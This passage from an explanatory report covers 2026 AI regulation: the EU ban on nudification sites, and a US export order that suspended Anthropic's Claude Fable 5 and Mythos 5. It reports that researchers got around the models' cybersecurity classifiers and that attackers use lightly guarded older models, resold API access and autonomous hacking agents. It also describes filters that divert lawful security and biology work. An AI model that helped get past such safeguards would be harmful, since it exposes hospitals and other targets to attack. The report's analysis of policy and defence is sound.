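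The test used a picture of a person who does not exist, to avoid undressing a real one. Because the ban covers only identifiable people, a site could claim that it would have refused a photograph of a real woman. That would be hard to believe, since the sites' main safeguard appears to be a box that users tick to confirm that they have consent. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to the sites' image processing or a legal safe harbour for tests with donated photographs.

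Earlier action against such sites had mixed results. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, or about 33 million a month. By June 2025, ten of them were offline or inaccessible in California. However, the ten leading sites received 38 million visits in October 2026. The two groups of sites differ, so these figures cannot establish that traffic grew, but they also provide no evidence that lawsuits have made the business smaller.

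National blocking has had a similar record. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the operator of Clothoff, one of the best-known services, to stop processing Italian users' data. Fourteen months later, Italians could still reach nine of the ten leading sites. Australia had more success with a company that ran three popular services. The company withdrew from the country in November 2025 after a formal warning from the online safety regulator. Companies that regulators can find and fine have a reason to leave, but their former customers can still use a competitor or a virtual private network.

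The sites depend on other businesses, which are easier to find. Mantzarlis reports that the sites use services from mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba cannot cut off a site that runs a downloaded copy.

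The ban also misses sites that only lead people to the tools. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, in or associated with deepfake pornography, which they summarise as one in six women members. Only eight had live manipulated images, and some of the other results were search records whose content may never have existed. For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages, which may run no AI themselves but place a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. The researchers want the EU to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and to require app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check their customers.

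### Early enforcement

No regulator announced a fine under the ban in its first days, and no large company appears to have withdrawn an image feature from the EU because of it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. It is unclear whether the ban was the reason, but the ban should be easiest to enforce against sites governed by an EU country's law.

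National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems embedded in the largest platforms and search engines. It would therefore normally handle Grok on X, while national authorities would handle a small site that runs someone else's model. As a result, the companies that are hardest to find fall to authorities in 27 countries. When the ban took effect, Austria had not named a competent authority, according to Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, which had campaigned for the ban. Ireland's AI office was five months old at the time.

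The European Commission notes that victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. However, a court order is of little use against an operator nobody can identify.

The Commission's first step was to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce the risks their services create. This is probably the more promising route in the short term because these companies have offices and assets in Europe, but the questions are still far from a penalty. The Commission had also opened an investigation of Grok under the same law in January 2026, before the nudification ban existed.

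The EU still has no fixed deadline for removing the pictures themselves. Shultz and colleagues contrast this with new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom that require removal within 48 hours. The EU's ban therefore gives a woman whose picture is already online less specific help than the American TAKE IT DOWN Act does.

### Britain's offence against tools

Britain has turned to criminal law. The Crime and Policing Act's offence against tools for creating sexual images of children was not yet in force in August 2026, so there is no record of prosecutions to compare with the EU's ban. In January 2026, ministers also promised to use the bill that became this Act to criminalise supplying tools designed to make intimate images of adults without their consent.

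The British approach resembles the first half of the EU's test, which concerns what a tool is for, but has no counterpart to the second half. It therefore protects developers of general software, including volunteers who publish open-weight models, much better than the EU's rule does. The offence would probably not have applied to Grok, which people use for many other purposes. The operator of a nudification app can try to avoid the offence by adding a few harmless features, although a court could look at how the app was advertised.

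England and Wales are stricter with users than the EU is. Since February 2026 it has been a crime there to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or a reasonable belief in consent, even if nobody else sees it. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague on his phone for his own amusement can be prosecuted under that law, while the EU's ban probably does not cover him and leaves the matter to each country's criminal law. By June 2027, a 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes with the public where serious harm to the victim is likely, but it does not require them to punish someone who makes one and keeps it.

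## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export law to order the company to keep both models from foreigners. Export law had once restricted encryption programs, and the two models are very good at finding mistakes in software. Anthropic responded by switching them off for all its customers, including Americans.

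### Why the same skill helps both sides

Suppose a hospital's booking website has a software flaw, a mistake in its code that exposes patients' records. A security engineer working for the hospital and a thief would both look for the flaw, then write a short program, called an exploit, to check that it opens the records. The engineer needs this proof because a busy hospital may not interrupt its bookings for a theoretical problem. She then writes a repair, called a patch, while the thief copies the records. Both could send an AI model almost the same request, and the model usually has no way to find out who owns the website.

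Even a patch can help attackers, because comparing the old version of a program with the new one reveals the flaw, and many people are slow to install updates. Greig (2026) reported in The Record that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare versions more than to find new flaws.

Defenders have used AI to find old software flaws very quickly. By Google's count, software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Microsoft issued about 100 advisories a month before June, but its October release contained 1,415. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers, patched more than 1,000 flaws in October.

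Attackers exploited very few of these flaws. At the time of release, they had used only one of Microsoft's 1,415. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws AI had found. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of known exploited flaws had risen 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. But the number of exploited flaws rose. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. A single exploited flaw can also affect thousands of victims.

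The evidence on AI-assisted attacks is less exact. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but that officials had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though there seems to be no public count to support this. The two statements are compatible because the attackers were mostly using AI to look for old, well-known weaknesses that nobody had fixed.

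### One model in two forms

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that anyone could use Fable 5, but that separate AI systems called classifiers would check users' requests. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

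Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of security teams and providers of important infrastructure that had been using an earlier version since April. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting security flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

In this arrangement, filters limit what people can create with the model, and vetting limits who can access it. The government's order instead regulated access to both versions by nationality.

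### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, or face criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

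Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for exports it could previously make freely. The department normally controls exports through published rules that apply to everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers, and have often followed them with public restrictions.

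The letter to Anthropic was much broader. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that goods will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country.

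The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its own servers and only an answer reaches her. Companies had relied on three of the department's advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that this kind of remote use is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. There does not appear to be a ruling, and the government withdrew the controls at the end of June, which probably left a court little to decide, much as happened in Bernstein's case.

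Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the consultation process the law requires for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The 1990s encryption rules had a similar defect, since applicants could not tell what officials would accept as a good reason for approval.

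### Why Americans lost access too

Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export", even if the release happens inside the United States. The rule is workable for a chip designer or a university laboratory, which knows the nationality of the few people who handle its controlled technology, but an AI company with a public website may know little more about a customer than an email address and a credit card number.

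Anthropic could not have complied by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and therefore suspended both models for everyone. Checking the account holder's nationality would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that many businesses had built the models into their own tools. An American company's customer service program, for example, might pass on questions from foreign employees or customers unknown to Anthropic.

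The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, presumably including some of the engineers who would have to work on the safeguards.

Nationality is a poor guide to how someone intends to use a model. The order restricted Canadian engineers protecting hospitals but not American criminals. It was better suited to the government's stated worry about foreign intelligence services, but those services are also the users best able to obtain an American identity or hire an American front company.

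The over-reach affected many people, but only briefly. Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was offline for 18 days. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and other models, so they lost only Fable 5's advantage over those models. Nobody seems to have measured the effects of that loss, such as flaws that defenders found later than they otherwise would have.

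### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export lawyers call this risk diversion. Officials had also learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

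Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It later tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight matched the most serious result. Anthropic also argued that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

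Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and outsiders cannot fully check either side's claims because the government has not published its evidence. The comparison with other models is a strong argument if the tests were fair, because an adversary gains little from a restricted model when an unrestricted one does the same job. Anthropic also reported that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

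Anthropic's argument that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that defeats the safeguards across the board, is less reassuring because its own launch announcement said that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. An official who expected the safeguards to fail generally could reasonably want to act first. But that concern does not explain why the order included Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters to bypass and was available only to selected partners. The risk of diversion explains this better, since some of those partners were outside the United States.

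Critics also asked why the Commerce Department had chosen only one company. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. The order was also a sharp change of policy. In May 2025 the same administration had announced that it would rescind a broader AI export rule, saying the rule would stifle innovation.

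### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity filters, returned before Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give it to certain "trusted partners" without a licence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter cited "significant progress" in talks and listed the approved organisations in an annex. Those organisations and Anthropic could also let their foreign employees use the model. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

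Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5, with filters | Mythos 5, without cybersecurity filters |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Public, with a stricter filter | Approved organisations, with talks on adding more |

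Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier would also interfere more often with harmless coding and debugging. Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing.

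Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not clear what had persuaded officials. If the new classifier did, some of the burden of the settlement fell on programmers whose ordinary work now went to a weaker model. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, and neither Anthropic nor its competitors have a published standard for when he would.

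Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed a system for scoring weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The score would reflect how much ability a weakness gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily somebody could learn of it. The first criterion is close to the House members' question about whether other models could do the same. A voluntary score would not bind a Commerce Secretary, but it would give both sides specific criteria to debate.

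On the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", though the company expected wider access within weeks. The government published no order for the restriction. A request like this can delay a model's release as effectively as a licence requirement, but customers have much less to challenge in court.

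### Lawful work that the filters turn away

A company can try to avoid an order like Lutnick's by controlling the model itself, as Anthropic had done by offering it in two forms. Such controls mainly burden lawful users whose work resembles an attack. Anthropic set its filters to divert requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones.

At launch, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most users never mention security or biology, so the rate could have been much higher among people who work in those fields. If they made up 3% of users and a filter interrupted every one of their sessions, the overall rate would still be only 3%. Most of the diverted sessions were probably lawful, since attackers are rare. Anthropic said that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

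Independent testers also had trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic keeps user submissions for 30 days to look for misuse. This safety measure therefore made the model harder for outsiders to assess.

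The filters have the clearest effect on biology. The August retraining of the biology filter mostly helped with health questions, education and clinical work. Anthropic says the filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 is not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the germ it protects against. A better filter could separate a homework question from a research question, but it could do little to separate two research questions that have the same wording and different purposes.

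Sending a request to a weaker model hurts the user less than refusing it. A biologist whose request goes to Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model, still gets an answer. But she loses Fable 5's help on difficult problems, where it would help most.

### How vetting selects users

Vetting gives a company information that the request doesn't contain. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, but the company can check whether the person asking works at a pharmaceutical laboratory.

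By late 2026 Anthropic had made granting access to vetted organisations a regular procedure. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's page on its current model, offers the model to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Security teams can also apply for advanced abilities on several other models, and life scientists have a separate verification programme. During the June dispute, by contrast, partners got access because Anthropic had invited them in consultation with the government, or because the annex to Lutnick's letter named them.

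Selecting organisations favours people with employers. A bank's security department or a large hospital can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software that thousands of companies rely on may have no institution to vouch for them, even though their code may need checking more than the bank's. A researcher in a country that American officials distrust would probably do worse. There seem to be no published figures on how many applicants each programme accepted or rejected, or why, so it is impossible to say how often this happens.

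Vetting also checks who users are, which does not guarantee how they will use the model. An employee of an approved company could misuse it, or a thief could steal the employee's password. Monitoring can catch some of this, but only after the unfiltered version has responded.

### Open models and resold access

In November 2026 the NCSC described how attackers had been working since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributes the attackers' speed and low costs to hacking software that runs with little supervision, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which programs use a model, and these resellers sell access that the developer has not authorised. Professional testers originally designed the hacking software to find weaknesses in their clients' systems,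 so it is another dual-use tool.

Attackers do not need new models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Loui said the attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the AI only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

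Lutnick's order would not have prevented such attacks. People can download open-weight models without an account, so nobody can check their nationality, just as nobody could check the nationality of people who copied PGP abroad. A reseller can hide a customer's nationality by providing access through someone else's account. Resale is also a serious problem for vetting, because the buyer of a stolen Mythos account gets the model without the cybersecurity filters. Filters are more effective against resale because they apply to every request to Fable 5, whoever paid for the account.

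The NCSC's evidence is much weaker as an argument against controlling leading models at all. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A modest model is enough for such attacks, so they are a poor test of what criminals could do with the strongest models against well-protected targets. Attackers may also be using older models partly because the filters on newer ones work, and the NCSC's figures don't include the attacks those filters prevented.

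There is some evidence that the strongest models do add to existing hacking capabilities. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network for testing hacking skills, even though its designers had not planted a flaw in it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Controls on models like these could have an effect that controls on their predecessors no longer would.

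Such a control can probably only delay the spread of these capabilities. A Lawfare article compares Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from late January 2026, with two leading American models released in late November and mid-December. A safety evaluation found that Kimi performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. If open models follow the leaders by a few months, defenders who get the best models first have those months to find and patch flaws in their software. From 12 to 26 June, Lutnick's order took that head start away from Glasswing's members but did not affect attackers using open models.
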